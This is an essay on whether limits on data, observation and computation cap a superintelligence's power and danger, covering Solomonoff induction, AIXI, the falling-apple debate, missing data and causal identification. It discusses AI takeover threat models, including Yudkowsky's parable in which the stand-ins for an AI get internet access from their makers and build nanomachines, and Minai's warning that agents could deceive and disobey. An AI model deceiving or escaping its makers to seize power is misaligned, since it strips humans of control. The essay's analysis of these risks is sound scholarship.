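# Do limits on data and sensing bound a general intelligence, and do they make it less dangerous?

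## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. A superintelligence would far exceed people, or large organisations of people, across nearly all of those tasks. Since the 1960s researchers have debated what would follow from building one, and some have warned that it could take control of the future out of human hands. One line of reply concerns information. Any system that learns about the world has finite data, sensors that register only part of what is there, and an internal way of storing knowledge that may lose or muddle some of it. The reply runs from these limits to a conclusion about danger in five steps:

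1. A learner can know about things it has not observed only through evidence.
2. Evidence is scarce, it covers only part of the world, and the learner encodes it imperfectly.
3. So the learner can predict and control the world only to a limited degree.
4. So it cannot gain decisive power over humanity.
5. So the danger from it is small.

The psychologist Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, sets out nearly all the steps above. He writes that people who tell stories of AI takeover confuse a future AGI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the entire future from the position and momentum of every particle. He argues that a real system would have to learn about people and objects one domain at a time, no faster than events unfold. Even the whole internet is a finite body of data, and without human cooperation the system would remain "an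 impotent brain in a vat". The systems theorist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that the supply of reliable information runs out, so extra computing power brings diminishing returns and is unlikely to confer anything near omniscience. Both also argue that an AI would have no drive to dominate anyone, but that argument doesn't depend on any of the five steps above.

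The sceptics are answering a tradition that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought humanity's survival depended on building one early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the idea as a danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that such a system would probably kill everyone, began his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph on the explosion. An early sceptical reply, Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), restated Bostrom's case as numbered propositions and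 argued that a system can do little to improve its predictions by modifying itself alone. It quotes Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough of a technological lead "to achieve complete world domination".

### Where the steps come apart

A person can accept any one of the five steps and refuse the next.

Yudkowsky accepts that knowledge has to come from evidence. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007), he wrote, "You cannot form accurate beliefs based on inadequate evidence." This counts against Pinker's charge that the pessimists are imagining an all-knowing demon. But Yudkowsky denies that evidence is scarce for a good enough reasoner, and he has described a hypothetical one that works out much of physics from a few video frames of a falling apple.

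Others grant that evidence is sparse and uneven but doubt that this makes predictions much worse. An engineer can predict how a gas will expand without tracking individual molecules, because most of the missing detail doesn't affect the answer.

The argument that limited foresight means limited power has a different weakness. Power depends on doing better than one's rivals, and their foresight is limited too. A chess program beats the world's best players even though it cannot calculate every line to the end of the game. The sceptics answer that chess is a poor model for politics or war. They may be right, but that is a separate claim about politics and war, which the finiteness of data does not establish.

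A system that could never dominate the world might still do great harm. In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Minai (2025) argues that the world's unpredictability is a reason for worry. Nobody can list in advance the situations an agent will meet, so a useful agent has to improvise, and Minai argues that the autonomy and creativity this takes would also enable it to deceive, disobey and injure. He adds that developers cannot predict how the agent will behave in circumstances they never thought of.

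### Evidence, observation and representation

To call evidence scarce, one needs a way of counting it. The standard method starts from a prior, meaning the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Under Bayes' rule the agent then multiplies its prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

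posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the strength of the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds.

Yudkowsky's example is a lottery and a black box that always beeps for the winning combination but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Suppose the lottery has only 65 combinations, so the prior odds that a given one will win are 1 to 64. A beep is four times as likely for the winner as for a loser, so it carries two bits of evidence and shifts the odds to 1 to 16. Beeps from a second, third and fourth independent box shift them to 1 to 4, then 1 to 1, then 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent. Yudkowsky's own lottery has 131,115,985 combinations, so 28 bits give odds of about 2 to 1, and 34 bits bring the chance of error under 1 per cent.

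This arithmetic gives some support to both sides. Even an ideal reasoner, an imagined agent that draws every valid inference from its evidence without using time or computation (some writers call this "unbounded rationality"), would need about 27 bits to reach even odds in the large lottery. But the number of bits needed grows slowly. The large lottery has about two million times as many combinations as the small one, yet even odds take only 21 more bits. Everyday life also supplies many bits. Mark Xu calculates that when he tells a stranger his name, the odds that he has that name go, for the stranger, from about one in a million to 20 to 1, which is roughly 24 bits from a single remark.

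The sum holds only if the boxes are independent. If a second box is wired to copy the first, its beep adds no evidence. Likewise, if all further data of some kind is equally probable under two rival explanations, no amount of it will help an agent tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Evidence also has to reach the agent through a sensor. Partial observability means that an agent's observations do not reveal the full state of its surroundings. A chess player sees the whole position, while a card player sees only one hand and has to keep several possibilities in mind while inferring the others from bids and discards. Most practical situations are also partially observable.

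What the agent then keeps is a representation, the internal form in which a trained system encodes what it has learned. A representation has to leave things out. As Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out, any physical agent has finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to the world, so it can only model its surroundings and never mirror them. Nor would a mirror be much use, because raw observations almost never repeat. Take black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, of which there are 2^100. If all were equally likely, an agent that saw one every second for eighty years would have about one chance in 400 billion of meeting the same image twice, and it could never learn what usually follows what. It can learn only by treating many different images as the same thing, a chair or a face. (Li goes on to derive language and logic from the energy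 cost of computing. That is a far more speculative claim, and the point about memory does not need it.)

An encoding can lose information without being defective. Problems arise when the agent discards something that matters, or when its representation is fragmented, meaning that its knowledge of one thing is encoded in disconnected pieces that share no structure. The agent's world model, which is whatever lets it predict the results of its actions, may then work in one setting and fail in another.

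Computing time is a separate limit from data and sensing. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued that people lack the information and calculating power to choose as economic theory assumed, by knowing every option, foreseeing every outcome and picking the best. Instead, they decide what is good enough and take the first option they find that meets that standard. He called this satisficing, and the wider idea bounded rationality. From here on, "bounded agent" means any agent with finite data, sensing, memory and computing time. This includes every person and every possible machine. Bounded agents can still be powerful, since people with these limits have run every army and government in history.

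### Ceiling, brake and unreliability

A sceptic who calls an AI "bounded" may be making any of three claims, which have different implications for safety.

A bound may mean a ceiling on what the system can ever know. In Heylighen's example, crime statistics and economic data may show roughly where and when offences cluster, but no system can predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because no reliable and accessible record exists of the feelings and circumstances that decide it. Such a ceiling rules out some feats however long the system works at them.

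Pinker's remark about the pace of events describes a limit on how fast a system can learn. A system that must wait for an experiment to finish will still learn the result. The delay gives people time, and how much that time helps depends on whether they notice what is happening and can act on it.

The remaining claim is that the system is unreliable, meaning that it has the information it needs but misuses it because its representation is faulty or it has too little computing time. It is far from obvious that this makes anyone safer, since an unreliable system may fail to carry out a harmful plan but may also do damage that a more competent one would have avoided.

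*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical result that bears on both how capable an agent can become and how quickly. It shows that an agent able to handle a wide range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings, so training the agent is at least as hard as learning the model. If learning such a model isn't feasible in some domain, the agent can't be guaranteed to perform well on long tasks there. It then has to learn as it goes, only as fast as it can interact with its environment. But lacking a guarantee doesn't mean the agent will fail, and people often act without one.

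### Limits for everyone and limits relative to people

Performance on a task can have a ceiling that is far above what humans achieve. Suppose the best possible forecaster would get 70 questions out of 100 right. A superintelligence could then beat human experts by at most 2 questions if they get 68, but by as many as 30 if they get 40. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence meets ceilings in some domains. Whether people are already close to those ceilings is a separate question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whom Heylighen cites, think people are close to the ceiling in many practical tasks.

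The best chess programs are far stronger than the best human players. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives ratings of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Taken at face value, that 706-point gap means Stockfish would win about 98 per cent of the points in a long match. The article warns against generalising from chess because the world is not a giant chess game.

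Superintelligence is usually defined by comparison with people. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Neither definition requires a system to do what no reasoner could do, so a proof that some prediction is impossible for everyone does not count against the possibility of superintelligence.

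The DeepMind report contains a section headed "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and it lists the limits that would bind any such system:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computing takes, how fast a computer can run, and how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace with enough precision, for instance on weather, organisms, economies or societies; large simulations take time too |
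| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build at all, and the time, energy and materials that building takes |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity theory | Problems that demand impractical amounts of computation, though often only in the worst case |
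| Logic | Questions that no procedure can settle, as in Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem |

Of the six limits, real time clearly slows a system without capping what it can eventually do, while ignorance mostly caps what it can do. Limits on physical manipulation do both, since some objects cannot exist and others just take years to make. The complexity limits are less strict than they look, because approximate solutions often work well and need only a small fraction of the worst-case computation. The list covers limits that any system faces, so it omits unreliability, which is a fault of particular systems. All six limits also apply to humans, so none of them by itself narrows the gap in ability between people and machines.

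Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind caution that the limits do not easily show whether a superintelligence could manage a given concrete feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. For example, calculating how much information a data centre could hold under the laws of physics does not show whether a system running inside it could cure ageing. The researchers also think that, despite these limits, progress is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least for large collectives of AI systems. They expect the level that machines reach to depend on how much further computing power and the efficiency of algorithms can grow.

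## How much could a perfect reasoner learn from very little data?

Yudkowsky thinks evidence is not scarce, because people waste nearly all of what they get. He argued this in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, and pointed to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal learning, as the upper limit on what a reasoner could learn from given data.

### The message from the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change brightness by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, some brightening and some dimming. People read the changes as a string of bits. After 96 bits they can tell the string is highly repetitive, and after five hours they find it forms a grid. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

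The next grid comes ten years later, when two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the physicists show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the remaining 224. After the first 128 bits of the second grid, the physicists settle on the five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate and leads to a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. Eventually the people realise that the senders are not very bright, persuade them to grant internet access, and build nanomachines in the senders' world. All this takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion years of human time.

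The people in the story stand for an AI and the senders for its makers. Yudkowsky concludes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" beside Newton's mechanics, but still "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

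He grants that there is a limit to what a reasoner can learn from data. One more bit can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. But he objects that people hear "bounded" and imagine a bound of familiar size. His example is a supernova, whose power is bounded but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

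The story supports a weaker claim, because its people spend ten years of a whole civilisation's effort on each grid and start with thousands of years of science from their own world. Early readers raised this objection, and one of them added that an AI with internet access would also start with accumulated science. That is a fair answer for real systems. But the apple claim is usually taken to be about a machine that has seen nothing else, and for such a machine the argument has to rest on the theory.

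### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964. It uses the Bayesian method and specifies the hypotheses and their prior probabilities, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

1. Take as hypotheses all the computable ones, meaning every rule for producing observations (or probabilities of observations) that some computer program can carry out.
2. Give each hypothesis the weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit of length halves the weight.
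3. After each observation, update the weights by Bayes' rule.
4. Predict the next observation by averaging all the hypotheses' predictions according to their current weights.

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates it with two numbers of a thousand digits. A very short program can print a thousand 9s, while a program for a thousand random digits has to contain more or less all of them. Under these weights, a theory whose program is 20 bits longer than its rival's starts at odds of about one to a million, and it needs 20 bits of evidence in its favour to reach even odds.

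AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, extends the scheme from predicting to acting. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It weights every computable environment by 2^−K and updates the weights using everything it has seen and done. It then calculates the total reward it expects, across the weighted environments, from every possible way of acting from then on, usually counting later rewards for less. It takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the process. AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its total reward. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though it doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

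### What the error bound promises

Solomonoff also proved that his predictor learns. Suppose the observations are bits. At each step the true environment gives the next bit some probability of being 1, which we can call μ, and the predictor gives its own probability, M. Square the difference, take the average over everything the environment might produce, and add up the results over all future steps:

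total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

Here K belongs to the true environment. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the general form, in which the limit is −½ ln P and P is the prior weight of the true environment. Setting P to 2^−K yields the formula above. (*A Philosophical Treatise* prints K ln 2, twice as much, because it counts the error on 0 as well as the error on 1.)

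The proof uses the fact that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the average, with weight 2^−K. The predictor therefore assigns any data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true environment assigns them, so its extra surprise over the whole sequence is at most K bits. At each step, the squared error is at most half the expected extra surprise, measured with natural logarithms. Converting from bits and halving gives the factor ln 2 / 2.

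The predictor's errors must shrink towards zero, because an endless sum can stay finite only if its terms do. This holds for every computable environment, including those whose behaviour changes over time. Few results in learning theory rely on such weak assumptions.

The bound allows errors to persist for a long time. If K is a million bits, the total error can reach about 347,000. A predictor that gave even odds on bits that were in fact certain would add 0.25 to the total each time, so it could learn nothing from the first 1.4 million or so bits and still satisfy the bound. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make a related point: if the shortest program is longer than the sequence, there is no guarantee that the predictor will get any bit right. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the result justifies the method "for long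 sequences of low complexity", but three frames of video are a short sequence, and nobody knows the complexity of the world they come from.

Learning can still be very fast when the future repeats the past. *A Philosophical Treatise* gives the example of an image, with a complexity of about a million bits, that appears repeatedly. Before the first showing, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After one showing, it allows only a few, because a tiny program can copy what has already appeared.

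The bound also applies directly only to predictions, not to explanations. If two theories predict the same pixels, the predictor can get every pixel right without knowing which theory is true.

### What the apple shows

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He argues against a stronger claim than the one in the story. On his reading, three frames would make the machine think Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity decently likely. He acknowledges that the passage might only mean that the machine would think of the equations, but says that a monkey at a typewriter could produce those. What matters to him is whether the machine could use what it had learned.

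The literal claim is almost trivial for an ideal reasoner. A program can compute the predictions of general relativity, so Solomonoff induction gives the theory some weight before the first frame arrives. The claim is informative only if it is about how much weight the theory gets, or about a real machine that has to search for its hypotheses.

titotal concedes a good deal. The first image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, some markings vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other, and from this a machine could infer solid objects in three dimensions. A third frame shows that speed can change. After that the returns fall quickly, since frame 2001 adds little to the first 2000. More pixels needn't help either: a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly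 more than a toy one.

A rough calculation shows which features of gravity the webcam could detect. It assumes that the apple falls one metre, the webcam takes 30 frames a second, and each pixel covers about a millimetre. The last row uses titotal's example of two 100-gram apples half a metre apart.

| Effect | Size | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance fallen between frames 2 and 3, compared with frames 1 and 2 | 11 mm | 11 |
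| Shift because gravity is slightly stronger lower down | about 50 nanometres | 0.00005 |
| Relativistic correction over the whole fall | 0.7 nanometres | 0.0000007 |
| Movement of each apple towards the other in ten seconds | 1.3 nanometres | 0.0000013 |

(titotal's own figure for the two apples is more than ten times smaller, because he treats the force in newtons as if it were the acceleration. The correction doesn't help the other side. As he points out, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls.)

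Acceleration is therefore clear by the third frame, so Yudkowsky was right to choose three. The rest of Newton's law can't be seen in the frames. The only trace of the inverse-square rule, by which gravity weakens with distance, is the effect in the second row, which is far too small to see. The frames also fit a spaceship that speeds up steadily, a floor that pulls on everything with constant force, or a world in which objects simply accelerate downwards. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to assume there is an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

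General relativity is harder still to detect. Its correction to the fall is of order GM/(rc²), or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. If each frame fixed the apple's position to within about a millimetre and showed the correction at full size, three frames would still supply only about a trillionth of a bit of evidence for distinguishing general relativity from Newtonian gravity. Good software can locate an apple to a small fraction of a pixel, but the evidence would still be far too weak. Nearly all of the correction also amounts to a slightly stronger pull, so an observer who had never measured the Earth's mass would just infer a slightly different value for the strength of gravity.

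So after three frames, the machine's odds between Newton and Einstein are practically its prior odds. Physicists needed other observations to tell the theories apart, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of less than a minute of arc per century and the slight bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal concludes that observations have to be "fit for purpose", made with the right equipment and with other influences removed. He adds that no real AGI would be as short of data as this one.

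### Which theory is simpler?

If the choice between theories depends on the prior, it depends on the length of their programs, and much of the discussion under titotal's post was about that length. One commenter objected that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default. The commenter argued that gravity at everyday scales fits Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, and that Einstein's equations might be as simple as Newton's, or simpler, to a mind fluent in curved geometry. They look long to people partly because people take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to describe it. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant acceleration. The commenter answered that this confuses how quick a theory is to compute with how short it is to state, and that Solomonoff's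 weights depend only on how short it is to state.

The commenter is right that running time doesn't count. But a hypothesis in Solomonoff's scheme is a program that outputs observations, so its length includes the instructions for getting predictions out of an equation as well as the equation. Neither side calculated the length of either program. The commenter also declined to defend the three-frame claim and allowed that it might be an overstatement.

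Others thought that the laws would make up only a small part of the program, which must also specify a camera, a planet, a light source and an apple to reproduce what the webcam records. One commenter suspected that AIXI might prefer more complicated laws if they made the rest of the program shorter. Another guessed that the fundamental theories fit into less than a kilobyte, so the megabytes in a few images should be more than enough to find them. But the images can favour a theory only if it affects their pixels.

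Some looked for such a difference outside the fall itself. One argued that a purely Newtonian world would have no chemistry, and so no apples or grass, which makes the existence of an apple evidence for deeper physics. Others hoped to derive the laws of electromagnetism from the light on the apple's skin, and relativity from those laws. titotal answered the second group that a webcam records only three colour intensities at each point, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum. He answered the first argument by pointing out that both pictures in his post were computer graphics, made by code that contained neither theory of gravity. A machine that has only images must seriously consider that it may be watching an animation, and the shortest program for an animation may include no physics. A defender replied that somebody must have made the animation, and that a reasoner could still ask which universes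 produce beings who render apples. An ideal reasoner would ask this, but how much it could conclude again depends on its prior.

### Uncomputability and the choice of computer

No machine can run Solomonoff induction. No general procedure can find the shortest program that produces given data, because some programs run for ever and no method can always identify them in advance. *A Philosophical Treatise* defends the theory as a "gold standard" and compares it with perfect chess, which is also out of reach, though Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a crude approximation. The comparison shows that an unreachable ideal can have useful approximations, but not that a good approximation to Solomonoff induction is computationally feasible. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The theorem doesn't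 establish how efficiently today's systems learn from data, which has to be measured.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language, and so on which "fixed universal computer" we choose in step 2. The invariance theorem limits this effect. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching computers changes every K by at most the length of the interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that, in a deterministic world, the switch changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. That constant hardly matters over a long sequence, but over three frames it can determine which theory is favored. An interpreter of just 50 bits can change a theory's prior weight by a factor of up to 2^50, about a quadrillion, and the frames of the apple provide no evidence to offset that change.

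One could insist on a "natural" computer, meaning one that doesn't make intuitively complicated things look simple. *A Philosophical Treatise* proposes testing whether a computer is natural by checking for a short interpreter for it on an agreed reference machine, but acknowledges that no such machine has been agreed on.

For an agent that acts, the choice of computer can do permanent damage. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" around any computable way of behaving, however foolish. The prior gives a high weight to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent behaves that way, but pays zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent conforms, everything it sees is equally probable whether or not this trap exists, so its observations never lower the probability it assigns to the trap. It deviates only if it expects very little reward from conforming. Otherwise, it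 could watch the world for a million years without correcting the mistake, because it would have to deviate to learn that the trap isn't there.

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI's Pareto optimality does not set it apart from other agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, and across all computable environments, every way of behaving meets this standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Rigged priors of this kind are artificial, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that building in extra exploration can reduce the problem. But an agent that explores is gathering more data, so with this remedy it is no longer learning nearly everything from the data it already has.

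### Are simpler hypotheses likelier to be true?

Solomonoff's scheme favours short programs, whatever the language. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject it as a guide to truth. The two economists, whose main concern is how missing data affect decisions, object that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ enormously in what they mean by it. They know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. They also ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could report what every plausible one predicts.

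The last complaint doesn't apply to Solomonoff's method, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data but weights them unequally. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly, though only relative to a chosen computer. The objection to the weights is more serious, but it has several answers.

One argument for favoring shorter programs comes from arithmetic. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many can have a probability above any given level. Past some length, every program must have a tiny probability. Some preference for shorter programs is therefore unavoidable in the long run, whatever the world is like. But the argument allows any ranking among the first trillion hypotheses, and it doesn't require probabilities to halve with each added bit of length.

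*A Philosophical Treatise* derives the halving from a seemingly neutral assumption. It assumes that some program of at most a given length generates the world, and that all bit strings of exactly that length are equally likely. A short program leaves room for padding. Each bit it saves doubles the number of strings that contain it and do the same thing, and so doubles its weight. This is the best argument for the specific weights, but the assumption is neutral only between strings in one particular language, and would favour different worlds in another.

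The treatise also appeals to experience. Nature is full of patterns that compress well, from the doubling of cells in an embryo to the spirals of petals and leaves, and the history of physics encourages the search for short laws. I. J. Good's successors can reasonably rely on that record, since the AI they imagine would have read about it. But a machine that has seen only three frames can't rely on it, because the record is itself a large body of data.

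Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that preferring simplicity is a means to reliable learning, even if the truth is complicated. His example is a system that learns to recognise seabass in underwater photographs by checking a set of candidate rules against labelled pictures and choosing one. If the set is so flexible that it contains a rule for any possible labelling, some rule will fit the pictures perfectly by luck, and its success doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. If the set is limited enough, theorems guarantee that with a large enough sample every rule's error on the sample is probably close to its true error. A learner that wants this assurance has to give up some fit for simplicity.

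Dominitz and Manski, who discuss an earlier version of Sterkenburg's argument, do not object to using simplicity in this way. They deny only that simplicity makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. Sterkenburg's argument also helps little with the apple, because its guarantees need a large sample of independent cases from the same source, and three successive frames of one fall are too few and not independent. The argument shows why a learner with little data should stick to simple rules, but it gives no reason to be confident that the simplest rule is right.

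## What can more of the same data never reveal?

Solomonoff's error bound applies to predictions of the next observation, not to facts that no observation reflects. A learner can stay ignorant of those facts however long it watches. Dominitz and Manski, the economists who reject Occam's razor as a guide to truth, base their doubts about superintelligence on identification problems of this kind. Their main example is missing data, which they find in nearly every data set that people collect to make decisions.

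### The people who did not answer

The Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households, had a response rate of 67.1 per cent in July 2025, down from close to 90 per cent a decade earlier. Suppose a survey with this response rate asks whether a household's income is above some level, and 60 per cent of respondents say yes. They make up 0.671 × 0.60, or 40.3 per cent, of all households. Another 32.9 per cent gave no answer. If all of those would have said no, the true share is 40.3 per cent. If all would have said yes, it is 73.2 per cent. In general:

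lowest possible share = response rate × share of respondents who say yes

highest possible share = lowest possible share + non-response rate

The width of this range equals the non-response rate, whatever the sample size. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the luck in who was picked, which could easily put the 60 per cent figure off by 3 points with a thousand respondents but by only 0.1 points with a million. The range stays 33 points wide because a bigger survey of the same kind reaches more people who answer and more who don't. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range but never to a single value.

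Philosophers call the wider problem underdetermination, in which several theories fit all the evidence. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that identification problems are often a bigger obstacle than sampling error in research that informs policy. He disagrees with philosophers who dismiss underdetermination as a puzzle of little practical interest.

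Dominitz and Manski see only two ways to narrow the range. One is to find a different kind of data. If tax records covered half of the households that didn't respond, the range would shrink to about 16 points. A capable agent could look for such records itself, and nothing in the argument counts against its finding them. The other way is to assume something about the missing answers:

| Assumption about the non-respondents | True share of yes |
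|---|---|
| None | 40.3 to 73.2 per cent |
| Their share of yes is within 10 points of the respondents' share | 56.7 to 63.3 per cent |
| Their share of yes is the same as the respondents' | 60 per cent |

Each row reaches a more precise conclusion than the one before, but the conclusion is less credible because it depends on stronger assumptions. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. The last row assumes that answers are "missing at random", which nobody can check from the survey itself.

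Election polls are an extreme case. In a poll of May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. With no assumptions about the non-respondents, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. That full range applies only to someone who ignores everything known about how Americans had voted before. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could follow up non-respondents and compare the results with election returns, though they warn that old patterns may not last.

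A machine that knows thousands of facts about each person may still be unable to fill the gaps in its data. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the missing-at-random assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more background variables, but Dominitz and Manski reply that there is no general reason why it should. In their example, people take a job only when it pays more than some personal minimum, so the wages that non-workers could have earned are missing partly because they were low. Two people may match in age, schooling and home town, and one may be out of work because the offers were worse. A million such pairs would not reveal the offers that people turned down. Another common practice, imputation, fills the gaps with artificial values. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, calls the attraction of this practice "the allure of making stuff up". Imputation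 doesn't help either, since the values come from an assumption.

### Seeing and doing

Some data are impossible to collect. We can't observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done under another, or what would have happened in a country that raised taxes if it hadn't raised them that year. These unobserved outcomes are called counterfactual, and the formula for the survey applies to them too. Suppose we want to know what share of patients would recover if everyone took a drug. The range of possible answers is as wide as the share of patients who didn't take it.

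Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a pair of causal models that shows what this means. Half of the patients took a treatment, and half of each group recovered, so recovery seems to have nothing to do with treatment. Two worlds that differ only in how the treatment works would both produce these records:

| What the records show | Share of patients | If treated, world A | If treated, world B |
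|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 1/4 | Recovers | Recovers |
| Treated, did not recover | 1/4 | Does not recover | Does not recover |
| Untreated, recovered | 1/4 | Recovers | Recovers |
| Untreated, did not recover | 1/4 | Does not recover | Recovers |
| Recovery if everyone is treated | | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A billion more records of the same kind would fit equally well with a world where the treatment does nothing and a world where it would cure every untreated patient who failed to recover.

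Records can also make a treatment that is harmful on average look beneficial. In another invented case from the same work, the survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, against 40 per cent if nobody did. The doctors had chosen well whom to treat, and about nine in ten of the untreated survivors would have died if they had taken the drug. Real hospital records raise similar difficulties. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives a limit on what can be identified from electronic health records, which mix a patient's physiology with the effects of the care process.

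The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first is seeing (how likely is recovery among people who took the drug?), the second is doing (how likely would recovery be if we gave everyone the drug?) and the third is imagining (would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?). Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost any system of causes, even complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. Neither more data from the same level nor more computing power would answer them. Exceptions exist, but if we drew a system at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of getting one would be zero.

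Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. Someone who already knows part of the causal structure, such as which variables can affect which, can sometimes calculate the effect of an action from observations alone. But they need a source for that knowledge. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise note that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those for associations.

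An agent that can act can instead run the experiment. If it gives the treatment to a hundred patients chosen at random, about 50 will recover in world A and about 75 in world B, which is normally enough to tell the worlds apart. The theorem is therefore a serious limit for an agent that can only observe, but a much weaker one for an agent that can intervene, though experiments take time.

Experiments also leave gaps. People drop out of trials or don't take the pills, which brings back the problem of missing data, and applying a result to a different population requires a further assumption. Trials also can't always answer questions at the third level. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. Compare a treatment that does nothing with one that saves every patient who would have died and kills every patient who would have recovered. A trial of either treatment will find 50 per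 cent recovery in both arms. But if a patient took the treatment and died, the answer to "would she have lived without it?" is no for the first treatment and yes for the second. Telling the two apart would require more information, such as a measurable trait that identifies the patients the treatment harms.

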